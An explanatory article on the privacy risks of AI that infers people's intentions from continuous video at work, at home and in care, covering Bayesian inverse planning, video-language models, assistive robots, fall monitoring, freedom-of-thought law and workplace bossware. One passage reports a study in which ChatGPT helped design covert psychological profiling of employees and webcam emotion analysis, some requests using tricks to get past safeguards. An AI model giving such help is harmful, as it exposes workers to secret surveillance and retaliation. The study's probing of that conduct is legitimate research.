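# Privacy risks of AI that infers people's intentions from continuous video at work, at home and in care

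## How AI infers intentions from video

Intention inference is an AI system's estimate of what a person is trying to do or will do next, based on their observed behaviour. Robotics researchers developed it so that machines could help people without waiting for a command. *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) gives the example of a welding robot that works out where its human partner will put the next car part. Video-language models, which answer questions about video in words, can now describe what someone in ordinary footage appears to be trying to do. Continuous video monitoring, the filming of a person over hours, days or longer, gives these models a lot of footage to analyse.

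Some people want to use AI that infers intentions from video to protect or assist people, such as patients who cannot speak. Others would ban it in certain settings, especially the workplace, and a third group would allow it with limits on who may use it and for what. Much of the disagreement is about what a system can actually infer from footage.

### Action, goal and intention

Suppose a man walks into his kitchen and fills a glass from the cold tap because he is about to take a pill. The video shows his action, which is filling the glass. His goal is the outcome he wants, which is to have water, and that is almost visible too. His intention is what he has committed to doing, which is to take the pill. The video doesn't show that until he takes out the pill, and perhaps not even then if his back is to the camera.

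*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a goal, which is a desired outcome, from an intention, which is a specific commitment or plan to act towards it. The idea of commitment comes from philosophy, where Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a person's strongest desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates the intention with which someone acts (the man fills the glass with the intention of taking a pill) from intention for the future, which may involve no action at all. For example, an employee who has decided to resign in the spring may not have done anything about it yet. A system that flags that employee is relying on habits that tend to accompany resignation, because there is no step towards resigning for it to detect.

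One movement can fit several intentions. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisonous. Video of his arm would look the same before and after he found out.

Rahimi and colleagues list further gaps between behaviour and intention. Some intentions never lead to action, some well-meant actions fail, and some helpful-looking behaviour serves a selfish end. They set these cases aside for their own system by assuming that the person on camera is neither deceiving anyone nor pursuing something unattainable, and on that basis they treat goal and intention as interchangeable. The assumption seems reasonable for a robot watching someone make coffee, but it is a poor fit for an employee with good reason to hide a job search from whoever owns the camera. Researchers throughout the field use "intention"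 loosely, and Hoffman and colleagues found it applied to anything from a team strategy to the choice of an object.

### Working backwards from behaviour

A person who plans starts from a goal and picks actions. Inverse planning runs the other way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people read one another, and it rests on what they call the principle of rationality: people tend to choose actions that get them what they want fairly efficiently, given what they believe. If so, each possible goal predicts some actions better than others, and the actions become evidence about the goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the pieces:

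P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person has done anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these actions if the person did have that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every goal on the list, then rescaling the products so that they sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

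Suppose a system monitoring the kitchen assigns probabilities to two goals the man may have, making tea and taking medicine, and initially rates tea as more likely. Then the man fills a glass with cold water. People usually do that when taking a pill and seldom when making tea, so the system raises the probability that he is taking medicine.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling a cold glass | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
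| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make tea | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Take medicine | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The products sum to 0.38, and 0.32 divided by 0.38 is about 0.84. The system has inferred a health matter that no frame shows.

The AI can also predict what a person will do next. Baker and colleagues do this by averaging the predictions under each possible goal, weighted by the goal's posterior probability. If the man would open the bathroom cabinet next with probability 0.9 when taking medicine and 0.05 when making tea, the overall probability that he will open it is about 0.77.

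The 0.84 may be too high, because the man may just be thirsty. If we give thirst a prior of 0.5, halve the priors of the other two goals, and assume that thirst makes a cold glass as likely as medicine does, the posterior for medicine falls to about 0.27 and the posterior for thirst is 0.68. The footage is the same in both calculations, and the first figure was high mainly because the list of goals was short.

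Inverse planning derives the likelihoods from a model of how a sensible person would act in that particular place, so the layout of a room affects what can be inferred. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. A wall blocked the way in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot ignored the gap and went the long way round, viewers gave a lower rating to the goal that the gap offered a shortcut to, as the model predicted. An observer can also learn from what someone conspicuously does not do. For example, a man who walks past the kettle is less likely to be planning to make a hot drink.

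The method also allows for people who hesitate and make detours. One number in the model sets how reliably a person takes the best available action, so an odd detour lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be erratic, have changed her mind or have just finished an errand, and they built a version of the model for each explanation. The version in which goals can change came closest to the viewers' ratings in the maze experiment. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled people as planning only a little way ahead and then planning again. Their system could infer goals from sequences of actions that failed or doubled back. They wanted machines to notice when someone needs help, but the same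 ability means that clumsiness or forgetfulness does little to hide what a person is trying to do.

### From a list of labels to free text

Both versions of the kitchen calculation needed someone to list the possible goals first. This is feasible at an assembly bench, but the list of goals a person might have at home is open-ended. Most of the research that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed kept to limited domains and short-term predictions.

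*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people infer someone's goal without considering every possibility. What they have just seen brings a few goals to mind, and they discard those that would make the person's behaviour foolish. For example, seeing someone boil a kettle may suggest that they want tea. The researchers tested this by asking 100 people to guess which English word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks, with between 145 and 807 possible words in each round. An observer who sees "ink" stacked up may think of "pink". If the next move puts a "t" on top of the "p", that guess no longer makes sense, because anyone spelling "pink" would have moved the "p" itself. A program that proposed a few words and filtered them this way resembled the human guessers more closely than one that considered every word in the dictionary. Both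 the program and the people also made the mistake of sticking to their early guesses after a misleading start.

Engineers had meanwhile turned to neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to map observations directly to intentions, so nobody has to specify probabilities by hand. Hoffman and colleagues note that these networks need a lot of training data about people and that their reasoning is hard or impossible to inspect. A network used as a classifier also still returns one label from a fixed set.

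Video-language models removed the need for a fixed set of possible goals. One part of such a model converts sampled frames into the kind of numerical code that a language model uses for words. The language model then uses this code to answer a typed question about the video. Training on large amounts of text has taught it roughly what people do with kettles, pill boxes and packed suitcases, so it can suggest a purpose for a scene that no programmer prepared it for. Rahimi and colleagues give the example of a kitchen video that yields "Make coffee" and "Heat water for tea". IntentVLM adds some specialised training, with one module to propose candidate goals and a second to choose among them, similar to the propose-and-filter scheme from the block-stacking study.

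With a fixed list, anyone could read the list and know what the system could report. Free text lets anyone with access ask new questions after the footage is recorded, and asking whether anyone in the house takes medication requires no more engineering than asking whether the dog is out. The prior is also hidden. In the kitchen calculation it was 0.4, and the man could have disputed it. A video-language model's equivalent assumptions are spread across billions of internal values, so nobody can look up the one it applied to him.

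### What a long recording adds

A month of video can provide a better prior than 0.4. If the man has taken a pill at eight on most mornings, a prior of 0.9 for medicine at that hour is reasonable. With tea as the only alternative, the cold glass then raises the posterior to about 0.99. The added certainty comes from his routine, since the evidence from the clip is unchanged.

Researchers have begun to test this kind of inference directly. For *EgoMonth*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected about 300 hours of first-person video from 20 volunteers, who recorded their daily lives for 20 to 120 days, and wrote 1,443 multiple-choice questions about it. Two of the 14 question types ask a model to infer the person's habits and personality. Chen and colleagues put these in the easiest of three levels because a habit recurs, so a model can miss many individual moments and still identify it, whereas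 remembering where someone left an object on a particular day depends on finding that moment. The models they tested did best on this level overall. A patchy or blurred record may therefore hide the details of a particular afternoon better than it hides someone's long-term habits.

*EgoMemReason* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models connect events across week-long video recordings of six people. Each of its 500 questions requires about five separate stretches of video on average, with some 26 hours of footage to search back through. Some require a model to link an event to one that happened days earlier. Others are about where a person usually uses their phone, or where they are most likely to go after lunch. The best system answered well under half of the questions correctly. To prepare the footage, Wang and colleagues had an AI model describe every 30 seconds of video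 in words, then built summaries covering ten minutes, two hours and a full day. This produced a written record of each person's week that a computer can search in moments. *EgoSelf* (2026), a design for a personal assistant, turns long-term footage into a compact profile of the user and trains a model to predict what that user will do next.

In all of this research, the subjects carried the cameras themselves. The results may not fully apply to wall-mounted cameras, which have a worse view of hands and objects but a better view of everyone else in the room.

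A system that has learned a routine can also detect a break in it, and companies already sell this capability to households. Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)* describes how cameras from the Amazon-owned company build up a picture of recent activity at a property, then notify the customer only about events that depart from it, with a written reason for each. Ring (2026) gave coyotes in the yard as an example when it announced the feature, which would presumably also flag a teenager who comes home at three in the morning. Motion triggers each recording, so the video is not continuous, and the written description covers only the first few seconds. But the recordings accumulate, and customers can search up to 180 days of them by typing what they are looking for (Ring, 2026).

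### Who watches at work, at home and in care

At work, the employer owns the cameras and controls when they are on, and the people filmed are employees, contractors and often customers. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes employers using the cameras in work-issued phones and laptops. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes AI-powered surveillance of delivery drivers. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that employers can now assemble "dossiers" and use them to punish workers or to try to predict their behaviour. These dossiers draw on many kinds of data, so they are not evidence that video alone can predict who will quit. Ring also sells cameras for construction sites, including a mobile trailer with a 360-degree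 view and AI-powered "security insights". The cameras are meant to catch intruders, but the crew also works in view of them all day. Negrón says that many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others track and score people without their knowledge.

At home, the account holder does the watching. Google's *Gemini for Home*, announced in 2025, replaced alerts such as "person detected" with sentences about what the person is doing. It also added an evening summary of the day called Home Brief and lets users ask questions about their video history in plain language, such as Google's sample question "What time did the kids get home?" A sample summary from Google names Diana and Sergei and describes a stranger as someone in a white T-shirt. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports a later update that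 lets what a camera detects trigger other devices in the house. These products mostly describe actions and leave the reader to infer the purpose. The people described include partners, children, cleaners and guests, many of them bystanders, meaning people caught on camera who did not choose the system. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, only adults with the "Admin" role can use the AI features, which can be turned off in the app's settings. Turning them off stops the descriptions and summaries, but the camera itself has separate controls.

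In care, the person watching may be a relative or a member of staff at a care home or hospital, and the person on camera often has failing memory, movement or speech. Inferring what that person intends to do is frequently the device's whole purpose. For example, a monitor that detects a resident trying to get out of bed can alert staff before a fall. Chen and colleagues hope that month-long video memory will be used in elderly care and cognitive support, among other areas. Families can also improvise with ordinary home cameras. If a daughter puts one in her father's sitting room and keeps the Admin role to herself, he can't control the AI features in his own home. In an institution, the operator normally controls them, unless its rules or the law give the resident a say. Cameras also record the care workers who wash and dress the person in care. The bedroom is their workplace, and their employer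 may be able to see the footage.

These settings share a concern about inferred data, which is information a system derives about a person rather than information a sensor records or the person supplies. Someone who walks past a camera can guess fairly well what it records, but has little means of guessing what a model will later infer from the footage. For example, a system might see a man getting a drink in his kitchen and infer that he is taking medicine he has told nobody about. If the inference is right, it reveals something about his health that he chose to keep private. If he was only thirsty, there is now a false entry about his health that he can't correct because he doesn't know it exists. Either way, the person reading it may be his employer, his carer or the relative who decides whether he can go on living alone.

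## The case for using it to protect and assist people

Suppose the man in the kitchen cannot use his hands, and a robot arm fixed to his wheelchair picks up the glass for him. He would like the arm to work out what he wants, because otherwise he has to steer every movement. People who favour intention inference start from users like him, then extend the argument to patients who are about to fall and workers who share a floor with moving machines.

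### Robot arms that fill in the rest

An assistive robot arm may move in six independent ways, but a typical joystick for it has three axes, so the user has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the gripper to turning it. Many people with severe motor impairments use controls that convey even less than a joystick. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) lists switches operated by sipping and puffing air, head tilts, eye trackers and sensors for brain or muscle signals, which give a computer limited and noisy information. Under shared control, the person gives rough commands, the system estimates which object they want, and the robot supplies part of the movement.

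Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, describe one way to make that estimate. Their method applies Bayes' rule repeatedly, and each answer becomes the starting point for the next:

1. The system starts with a list of the objects within reach and gives each the same probability.
2. It measures how far the gripper is from each object. Nearer objects are more likely targets.
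3. It compares the user's joystick command with the command the robot would need to reach each object. The closer the match, the more likely the object. Averaging over two seconds smooths out jerks and corrections.
4. It multiplies both likelihoods by the object's current probability and rescales the results, as in the kitchen example.
5. Before the next round, it shifts some probability between the objects to allow a 10% chance that the user has changed their mind.

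Suppose a cup and a bowl are on the table, and the user nudges the arm roughly towards the cup.

| | Cup | Bowl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood of this distance | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood of this joystick command | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| New probability | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The cup now leads by 0.56, and the method uses this lead as its measure of confidence. If the lead is below 0.3, the robot doesn't help. Above that, the robot's share of the movement grows with the lead, up to 70%, and the user keeps the rest. After allowing for a change of mind, the method starts the next round with the cup at 0.72. A second identical nudge raises it to 0.90, so two imprecise pushes are enough to identify the cup. Like inverse planning, the method has a setting for how reliably people act on their goals, which can allow for an impairment or an awkward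 control.

Jain and Argall tested this method on 12 able-bodied people who had never operated a robot arm. The participants first watched 30 recorded arm movements and named the object each was heading for. The method was right for more of the time than they were, perhaps because people often preferred to say they were unsure. The participants then steered the arm themselves to fetch objects and pour. They finished faster and switched modes less often when they had help. Help based on both the joystick and the distance saved more time than help based on distance alone.

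Confidence matters in this design because Jain and Argall think help towards the wrong object is usually worse than no help. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) supports them with a later experiment in which 13 able-bodied people steered a mobile robot through tasks with several steps. They succeeded 76.4% of the time working entirely by hand, but only 45.0% of the time with the distance-only version of Jain and Argall's method. Methods of this kind tended to favour whatever was nearest, and one predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener. With the CASPER system, which gives a vision-language model the robot's camera view and the user's recent movements, the success rate was 88.9%. Most of its advantage in identifying intentions came from general knowledge, such as that pasta goes in a pan. It also queries the model several times, makes a suggestion only if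 enough of the answers agree, and waits for the user to confirm.

Some users could say what they want. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 17 able-bodied people give a robot arm spoken instructions. The arm made the large movements, and participants used a joystick to grasp and release. They found this less tiring than using the joystick throughout, but trusted it less. Speech removes much of the need to infer a goal, so the argument for inference is strongest for people who cannot speak or whose speech a computer cannot follow.

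The people with most to gain barely appear in this research. All 42 participants in those three studies were able-bodied. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one man, paralysed from the waist down, who controlled a robot arm through a cap that read his brain activity. He moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes when a camera-based AI system inferred what he was trying to do, but could not complete the task without it.

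None of these systems needs a record of the user's life. Jain and Argall's method used joystick commands and the position of the arm, with no video of the person, and its estimate is no longer needed once the gripper reaches the cup. The user also finds out about mistakes, because the arm heads for the wrong object. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users may notice this late, and proposes moving the arm in a way that makes its target clear early. An employee flagged by software as likely to resign gets no such signal. Assistive robots are therefore good evidence for brief inference to help someone who asked for it, but weak evidence for months of monitoring.

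Supporters can answer that a good assistant needs some memory. Jain and Argall planned to fit their reliability setting to each user, which means keeping data on how that person handles a joystick. Such data could show that a disease is getting worse, but it reveals much less than a month of video from someone's kitchen.

### Spotting a fall before it happens

Hospital patients fall about three to five times per 1,000 patient-days, and staff can't stand by every bed. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of electronic monitoring meant to prevent falls. Three evaluated a system that combined depth cameras with AI. In two of these, the system gave staff a median warning of about 28 seconds before a patient left the bed unattended. This is a simple form of intention inference, since the system detects that a patient still in bed is about to get up. Around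 four in ten alarms were false at first, though accuracy later improved.

To prevent a fall, a monitoring system has to alert staff before it happens. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,002 admissions to a South Korean hospital ward before it had AI cameras with 3,002 afterwards. The system alerted nurses mainly to patients who were already on the floor, squatting or bending over. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although with so few falls the study could have missed a real benefit. Lee and colleagues concluded that prevention depends on earlier signs, such as a patient trying to climb over the bed rails. An Italian system described in *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* alerts nurses to risky situations as well as falls.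 Its 79% reduction in falls was the largest significant one that Harerimana and Mchunu found.

Most studies in the review reported fewer falls once monitoring began. However, only two, including the Italian one, had a comparison group over the same period, so other changes on the wards may explain part of the drop. Only four of the ten studies that looked at injuries found a significant reduction in falls that caused them. In 17 of the 25 studies, people did all the detecting without AI.

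Even if the benefit is real, it may not require a camera. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* reports a trial in which patients fell three to four times as often with a contact mat as with a radar-based monitor that warned staff when they were leaving the bed, although there were few falls. The Korean ward used cameras but blurred the images and deleted recordings after a day. Staff can be warned that someone is getting up without recognisable images or recordings that are kept for long, so fall prevention is a poor argument for a system that keeps detailed video and answers any question about it.

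### What staff and families say

*Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson, 2023) reports interviews with 16 staff at three Swedish nursing homes. Of about 50 residents, most with cognitive impairment, 44 had a camera in their room. Some also had bed alarms, which a slipped blanket or an arm over the edge of the bed could set off. Checking in person meant opening a door and often waking someone. With a camera, a staff member alone on a night shift could look first ("that was just the blanket, but there, Greta is up", as one put it) and then go to whoever needed help.

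Staff said residents slept better and needed fewer sedatives, although the researchers did not measure either. Some thought a glance through a camera intruded less than a person walking in several times a night. Here the staff made the inferences themselves, but AI could plausibly take over the job of separating false alarms from real ones.

The staff were also clear that cameras could not replace visits. A camera doesn't show a fever or a soiled bed, and it can't comfort an anxious resident. The homes limited each viewing to a few minutes and logged who had watched. Even so, one staff member knew of someone who had hung a cap over a camera because they felt monitored. The interviews contain only the staff's account of how residents felt.

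Many relatives like the idea of a camera at home. For *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (2017), Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues showed 24 people in Northern Ireland a short film about home cameras and asked for their views. Of those who answered, 91% thought a camera was a good or very good idea in the home of a person with dementia who lives alone. They hoped it would bring peace of mind and let their relatives stay at home longer. One woman was more comfortable with a camera in the hallway but thought one in a living room or bedroom would take away a person's rights.

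UK law requires anything done on behalf of someone who lacks the capacity to decide to be the least restrictive option. Mulvenna and colleagues therefore ask whether a camera might restrict a person less than moving them out of their home. Someone who moves can lose their neighbours, their routines and their say over who comes in. Their new room may have a camera anyway, as most did in the Swedish homes. If the only choice is between moving and a camera in the hallway, the camera looks less restrictive.

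There are often other options, such as more visits or a sensor that takes no pictures. The argument also assumes that a camera delays the move, which the workshops did not test. A system that reports every night-time walk and every forgotten pan could instead lead a worried family to move their mother sooner.

The relatives' approval also can't substitute for hers. Only two of the 24 participants had dementia, and the other 22 were caregivers. Mulvenna and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by HC-One, a British care home company, in which 87% of relatives supported visible cameras in care homes, compared with 63% of staff and 47% of residents. Residents have to live with the cameras that give their relatives peace of mind, and dementia may leave residents unable to give or refuse consent.

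### Working beside a machine

At work, the argument begins with robots that operate near people. A robot that passes tools to a worker has to estimate where the worker's hand will be, and one that drives around a building has to predict where people will walk so it doesn't hit them. According to Hoffman and colleagues, robots that move around people mostly predict the next movement and rarely infer anything deeper. Hoffman and colleagues also cite repeated findings that robots can make joint work smoother and more satisfying when they anticipate their partner's actions.

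The same reasoning applies to accidents. A system that predicts that someone is about to step behind a reversing forklift could stop the forklift in time. This is plausible, but evidence that robots and people cooperate better does not show that workplaces have fewer injuries.

Employers can therefore object that a broad ban would also prohibit harmless tools. A law against predicting what workers will do would cover both the forklift's brake and software that guesses who will resign. Bills in California have used "predictive behavior analysis" to describe systems that predict a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions, and a robot that predicts where a hand will go is predicting behaviour. An employer might have to remove a safety device that no worker had complained about, or pay a lawyer to find out whether it was legal.

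This is a good objection to banning software based on what it can do, but it is weaker against a ban on particular uses, such as keeping predictions about named workers or using them to decide whom to discipline. The brake doesn't need names or footage more than a few seconds old.

Some helpful workplace tools can also carry privacy risks. Hoffman and colleagues describe research on robots that estimate a partner's fatigue, stress or ability. A robot that slows down for a tired worker is helpful, but if it also stores the estimate, the employer has a record of who tires first. Unlike the man with the robot arm, the worker probably didn't choose the machine and can't switch it off.

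## The case for forbidding it in some settings

Suppose an employer's software could tell, without error, which employees were planning to leave. Some supporters of a ban think this would be worse than software that makes mistakes, because employers would trust it and act on it. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) describes two ways that inferences about people's minds can harm them. On the "error pathway", an institution relies on a wrong inference. On the "success pathway", the inference is accurate enough to reveal a secret or a weakness, so better accuracy makes such inferences more useful for surveillance.

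Some researchers who build these systems share the concern. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a paper on inferring people's beliefs and goals from their movements, warns that a reliable model could let a state or company predict a person's dissent or ill health without their knowledge. It considers robotics a more suitable use, provided that the robot uses the goals it infers to assist people and not to track or profile them.

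### Freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of thought. States may restrict freedom of expression when necessary, for example to protect public order, but they may never interfere with freedom of thought, even in an emergency. Article 18 therefore appeals to people who want a ban, because if inferring someone's intentions interferes with their thoughts, no reduction in falls or staff turnover can justify it.

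The treaty doesn't define "thought", and international courts have usually decided cases on other grounds. In *Freedom of thought*, Shaheed (2021), then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed four elements of the right, two of which bear on intention inference. Under these, nobody may be forced to reveal their thoughts, and nobody may be punished for them, whether "real or inferred". The second element covers intentions a person has not carried out. The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted that an intention to vote for a particular party can count as a thought.

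The rule against forced disclosure doesn't fit cameras well, because filming people as they go about their day doesn't force them to reveal anything. Shaheed discusses proposals to treat diaries and search histories as thought, and warns that protecting them absolutely would cause complications, including in the justice system. Extending that protection to visible behaviour would cause more complications. Juries often infer intent to kill from a defendant's actions, which an absolute right would seem to forbid.

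The rule against punishment fits better, because it concerns what happens after the inference. Shaheed argues that punishing someone for a thought can violate the right even if the thought was identified wrongly, and that private organisations as well as states can do this. An employer who sacks a man because software infers that he intends to join a union has punished him for a thought, and cannot defend this by showing that the software was right. However, Shaheed presents this as a widely held view of the right, with little case law to support it. The treaty also binds only states, so the man would need a national law that applies to his employer.

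Writers on mental privacy want protection to begin earlier, with the data. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* made an early case for a right to mental privacy, prompted by advances in brain imaging. The article *Mental privacy* argues that if thought is inviolable, the data others could use to infer it should be too. This principle is workable for brain data, which few organisations have reason to collect except to make such inferences. But if applied to video, it would cover nearly all footage of people, including a family's holiday films, because almost anything a person does on camera supports some guess about their intentions.

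UNESCO's 194 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025 (UNESCO, 2025). It covers neural data and also non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states, such as eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. Video isn't among the examples, but the wording seems broad enough to include footage used to infer intentions, and many eye trackers are themselves cameras. Horiuchi also reads the Recommendation as applying the same ethical principles whatever the source of the data, and notes that UNESCO asks states to consider treating such data as sensitive.

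UNESCO's Recommendation is non-binding and calls for only a partial ban on employers' use of data that reveals mental states. States would prohibit employers from using this data for purposes that are illegitimate or that workers haven't agreed to, and from collecting it outside working hours. An employer with a legitimate purpose and the workers' agreement could therefore still collect the data during working hours and use it. A stricter rule requires each worker to opt in and lets them opt out at any time, but UNESCO applies it to neurotechnology, which doesn't include ordinary cameras.

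### People change their minds

An employee might decide in February to resign in the spring. If her employer's software correctly detects this, her manager may give someone else the promotion she was due. If her partner then loses his job in March and she decides to stay, she has lost a promotion because of a resignation that never happened. More accurate software wouldn't have prevented this, because in February she had not yet decided to stay.

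Shaheed raises a related concern about terrorism laws that let authorities prosecute people without proving that they did anything correspondingly serious. Some states have made it a crime to open online material that could be useful to someone preparing an attack. The ordinary law on attempts requires some step towards the crime, so a person who has only thought about it can still turn back. The employee had no such chance because her manager acted before she had done anything.

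Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. If an employer denies an employee a promotion because the software predicted she would resign, and she resigns as a result, the prediction will be counted as correct and nobody will learn that she might have stayed.

However, it is sometimes reasonable to act on an inferred intention. A hospital bed alarm does so when it warns a nurse that a patient is about to get up, and if the patient lies down again, the nurse has only made an unnecessary trip. A manager who trains a second person to do the employee's job also does her very little harm. Violence is a harder case. An employer with good reason to think that someone is about to attack a colleague can't be expected to wait, but sending the person home for the day, unlike dismissing them, gives them a chance to calm down. The possibility that people will change their minds is therefore a good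 reason to forbid penalties for inferred intentions, but a weaker reason to forbid the inference itself.

### An employer who can act first

A worker who plans to make a complaint is usually safer if the employer doesn't know yet. If she is dismissed after she complains, she can argue that it was retaliation, but she has no complaint to point to if the employer infers her plan and dismisses her first.

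The employer could also easily find another reason to get rid of someone. According to *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), "bossware" (software and devices that monitor workers) lets employers continuously track body movements, voices and facial expressions, flag infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, and automatically add up minor ones for discipline. Most people break small rules now and then, so the employer could look through the recorded infractions for one to use.

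Workers who want to form a union are especially vulnerable because they have to talk to one another for some time before they are strong enough to go public. Shaheed reports that scholars worry employers who monitor brain activity might punish workers for inferred thoughts about unionising. Employers could misuse inferences from video in the same way. A care resident who plans to tell an inspector about poor treatment may depend on staff for food and washing, and those staff would be the first to find out.

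In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a study based on the first-hand experience of 25 workers in fields including healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning and hospitality. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that the coalition found bossware to be widespread across industries, particularly bossware that collects biometric data such as facial features or gait. Employers often used it without workers' knowledge, and some systems kept collecting data outside working hours. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations, told Lansing that secret tracking of workers' emotions was among the scariest things they learned about. He also said that some workers had lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to.

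Accounts from 25 workers can show that a practice exists but not how common it is, and labour organisations may hear mostly from people with grievances. The finding closest to intention inference is that some employers use predictive analytics to estimate the lowest wage a worker would accept, a practice the coalition calls "surveillance wages". The estimate predicts what a worker will do, and a more accurate estimate lets the employer pay less.

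The coalition regards four new California laws on AI at work as a start, and makes four further demands:

- Employers, not algorithms, should make decisions about workers, who should have a right of appeal.
- Workers should have the right to know when and how their employer uses bossware, and to see and correct their data.
- The law should prohibit intrusive and harmful uses.
- All workers should have protection and the power to enforce their rights.

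Only the third is a call for prohibition, and the others would allow bossware to continue under tighter rules.

An employer who wants a system for predicting resignations or complaints may be able to get a design from a chatbot. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 110 surveillance-related requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. Half were plain requests, and the rest used tricks to get past its safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. One of them asked for a product that would covertly profile employees' psychology. The reply explained how to estimate how likely each employee was to resign or make a formal complaint, and how far they agreed with management. It included disclaimers about privacy law, but the design still profiled people without their consent.

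That design relied on signs such as emptier calendars and less contact with colleagues, and did not mention video. In response to other plain requests, however, ChatGPT supplied a design and code for analysing job applicants' emotions by webcam, and recommended cameras in drivers' cabs as part of a system that would also infer the drivers' emotional state.

Hussain chose the requests to show a range of possible responses, so the results don't measure how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance in general. Only one person judged the responses, although ratings from two AI models mostly matched those judgements. ChatGPT may also behave differently now. Nobody built the profiling product or checked whether it could predict a complaint, but the test shows how easily someone could get a plan for one. Hussain thinks that a skilled engineer could probably manage without a chatbot, but that less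 skilled people could gain a meaningful advantage from one.

Employers may also have good reasons to want this information. A manager who knows that someone is about to leave can offer them a raise, and one who expects a complaint can deal with the cause. But managers can ask people whether they are happy, and an employer who wants to fix a problem on the night shift only needs to know that the night shift is unhappy. Names become useful when the employer wants to treat individuals differently, and an employer who uses the software to decide who needs a raise to stay can also use it to identify who will stay without one.

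### Don't people do this anyway?

Continuous video monitoring makes it harder for people to keep some of their intentions to themselves, as they usually can in ordinary life. People guess one another's intentions all day, and hardly anyone thinks it should be illegal for a manager to notice that someone has lost interest in next year's plans. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, calls this kind of inference a critical social skill, but adds that hiding one's own mental states is one too. Private spaces have legal protection partly because they offer a refuge from other people's inferences.

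Supporters of a ban can reply that a supervisor can watch a few people for part of a shift, while software can watch everyone all day. Someone who can hide their boredom through a meeting probably can't hide it for eight hours. This is a good argument against continuous monitoring, but a weak one against a single shop camera that the owner checks after a theft.

A written AI prediction can also outlast a manager's hunch and follow someone to another department or employer. In an announcement of research on bossware from Northeastern University, Ganesh Sitaraman of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator said that workers probably have no idea their data is going to unknown data brokers and technology companies. Deletion or a ban on selling the data would solve much of this problem, so permanence is a better argument for limits than for forbidding inference altogether.

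One-sidedness is harder to fix. An employee sitting across from her manager can see suspicion in the manager's face and explain herself, but she can't do that with a camera. Telling her about the system helps a little, but she still doesn't know what it has inferred about her, and she may lose her job if she refuses to be filmed. Deleting the footage after a day doesn't help if her manager has already acted on it. Managers have always had some of this advantage, but AI increases it enough to make one-sidedness the best of the three replies.

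Another objection is that inferring intentions from outward behaviour isn't mind-reading, which is true. Chandler points out that people smile in stressful situations as well as when they are amused, so a smile doesn't prove amusement. But brain scans also rely on inference. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* accepts that they can't really read thoughts, and only allow conclusions to be drawn from differences in brain activity. Anyone who thinks a brain scan can threaten mental privacy therefore can't dismiss video just because it involves inference.

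Horiuchi adds that decision-makers receive a claim about someone's mind, which can affect that person whether or not it is true. A manager who reads that an employee is "likely to resign" may treat them differently even if the prediction is wrong. This answers the objection in cases where someone acts on the claim. It doesn't show that the inference itself violates an absolute right, especially when the behaviour took place in front of other people on a shop floor. Behaviour in a kitchen or bedroom is different, but the ordinary right to privacy already protects it, and that right allows exceptions.

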